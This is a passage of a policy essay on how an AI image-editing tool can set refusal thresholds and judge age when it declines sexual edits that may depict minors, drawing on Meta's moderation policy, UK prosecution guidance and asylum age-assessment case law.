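*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which means *p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

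If making the forbidden image and wrongly refusing were equally bad, the company should refuse when the probability is above 0.5. If making the image is nine times as bad, it should refuse above 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 0.01. Nobody can measure this ratio precisely, but in the example a rough idea is enough. If the forbidden image is at least two and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal, the company should refuse at any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, so the relation between the two conditions makes no difference to the decision. This relation matters more when both estimates are small and their total is near the threshold.

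The right threshold also depends on the consequences, since refusing an edit denies someone a picture while reporting a user can start a police investigation. Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave great weight to the risk from reporting users. In 2022, the press reported on a training document that instructed Meta's moderators to "err on the side of an adult" when they were unsure of someone's age. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, confirmed the policy and attributed it to privacy concerns for people who post such images, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's content moderation allegedly misclassifies some cases of child sexual abuse* (2022).

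According to Engadget, a moderator following that policy might still remove a doubtful image for breaking Facebook's other rules, but would not report it to NCMEC as suspected CSAM. Moderators objected, and Apple, Snap and TikTok handled such reports differently, according to PetaPixel's *Two Separate Reports Scrutinize Facebook’s Policies and Algorithm* (2022).

Meta's concern was legitimate, since a false report can seriously harm someone who posted a lawful picture of an adult. But if moderators followed the instruction literally, an image with a 45% chance of showing a minor could go unreported, and a real child might stay in danger. It would be better to refuse at a low probability and let a trained reviewer decide whether to report.

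### When evidence and appearance conflict

#### Proof of adulthood and a childlike result

A passport proving that a singer is 30 doesn't justify a sexual picture in which she looks nine, because her actual age doesn't change what the picture shows. People who receive it later won't see the passport, and some may think the picture shows a real child.

A passport doesn't show how old the 27-year-old woman was in her old photograph, and a user could submit someone else's. If proof of adulthood could override the apparent-age test, people who de-age celebrities would benefit most, because a celebrity's date of birth is easy to find.

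A claim that the girl in a picture is a de-aged adult may also be false. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, warns that technology can make real photographs look AI-generated, so the claim could conceal a photograph of a real child.

Proof of adulthood should still count for an unedited photograph of an adult who looks young, as it can under the EU's optional exemption.

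#### An adult look and evidence of a minor

Apparent age is at best an estimate of a person's actual age. Once a checker has good evidence that a girl is 15, they learn nothing more about her age from her looking 20. Apparent age is even less reliable in an edited picture, since the editor may have made the person look like an adult.

British asylum policy once used a similar rule for people who said they were children but had no documents. The policy, as quoted in the Court of Appeal's *BF (Eritrea) v SSHD* (2019), let officials treat someone as an adult if their appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggests that they are significantly over 18", unless other credible evidence suggested they were a child.

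The Court of Appeal ruled the Home Office's age assessment policy unlawful, but the Supreme Court later reversed the decision. In the meantime, interim guidance required the person to look 25 or over, according to the Refugee Council's *Court of Appeal rules the Home Office age assessment policy as unlawful*. This is the same seven-year margin as in the earlier classifier example. The Council of Europe goes further and applies a "presumption of minor age" while officials assess a person's age.

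The comparison isn't exact, because an asylum official can interview the person and an image editor has only a picture. The editor's judgment is therefore less reliable, which is a reason for more caution. Wrongly presuming that someone is a child also does less harm in image editing, where it only prevents an edit, than in the asylum system, where it may place an adult in accommodation meant for children.

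The same reasoning applies to what users say. If a user says the person in a photograph is 16, the tool should refuse a sexual edit even if she looks 25. But it should not accept a user's claim that she is 25 if she looks 16. Someone who wants the edit has an obvious reason to overstate her age and hardly any reason to understate it.

### What the test costs adults

The combined test disadvantages adults mainly on services that allow intimate edits with consent. On such a service, the woman of 22 who naturally looks 16 could pass the source-age test by taking a new photograph during an identity check, but the edit would still fail the combined test because the result would look like a minor.

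A tool should refuse her too. Her passport would be no defence under the British impression test, and other people who saw the picture could not know that she looks that young in real life.

This is unfair to her, and the same people, including some adults with Down syndrome, would be refused again and again because of their faces. But she can still take a real nude photograph of herself, which British law judges by her actual age, so she loses only an automated edit. That loss seems acceptable, provided the company doesn't also close her account or report her as an offender based on a classifier's estimate.

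The burden of proving age is heavier when it falls on a victim. A woman who wants a platform to remove an edit of her childhood photograph may no longer have the original, or may not know its exact date. The platform should accept her account of her age in the photograph, because at worst it would mistakenly remove a sexual fake of an adult. In the United States, the burden can also fall on someone accused of merely downloading a de-aged picture.

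According to the Crown Prosecution Service, English prosecutors rarely need to argue about age, because most of the images they handle are unambiguous. In a case with many images, they may not need to resolve the borderline ones. Where age is in dispute, the jury decides it as a question of fact, and neither side can call an expert on how old the person looks. An age classifier's estimate would presumably face the same objection, so the jury might never see a score that justified refusing an edit.
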